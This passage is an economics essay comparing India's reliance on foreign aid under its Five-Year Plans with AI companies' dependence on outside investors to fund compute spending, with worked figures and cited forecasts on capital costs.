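Foreign aid let India install machines that it had neither made nor paid for with exports. Outside investors do the same for an AI company. Bhagwati and Chakravarty describe the hope behind the Third Plan as "using aid to end aid", meaning that foreign money would support India until it could finance its own growth. In their simple model, this works if people save a larger fraction of additional income than of existing income. The need for aid then shrinks every year until it disappears.

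The corresponding condition for an AI company is that revenue grows faster than spending on compute. Suppose a company has $6 billion of revenue and spends $10 billion on compute in the first year, and its compute spending doubles every year. If revenue triples every year, investors have to supply $4 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and nothing in the third. If revenue only doubles, they have to supply $4 billion in the first year, and that amount keeps doubling every year.

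India's planners counted on aid that other governments could withdraw. As the country's need grew, aid rose from 0.4 per cent of national income in 1955–56 to 3.7 per cent in 1965–66. War with Pakistan then disrupted the aid, two severe droughts followed, and the government postponed the Fourth Plan by three years.

AI companies and their suppliers have taken on similar risks. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Their forecast of Amazon's spending is based partly on large orders for computing capacity from OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors stopped funding the AI companies, their suppliers could be left with data centres that nobody was paying for.

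Outside finance may also become more expensive as the industry grows. In their main model, Wachter and Wachter assume that investors around the world supply any amount of capital at a given rate of return. This was reasonable in 2022, when the five firms' investment equalled 3.3 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States. They forecast that it will equal 13.7 per cent in 2026, and borrowing on that scale probably affects what everyone pays for capital. When they let returns adjust to the prospect of further AI booms, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

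Investors also have different aims from donors. India received aid from both sides in the Cold War largely because each wanted its friendship, and much American aid came as food that the United States had in surplus. Neither side needed Indian steelworks to make a profit. An AI company's investors expect a profit, so a company that keeps putting everything into research must persuade them that customers will eventually pay for the results.
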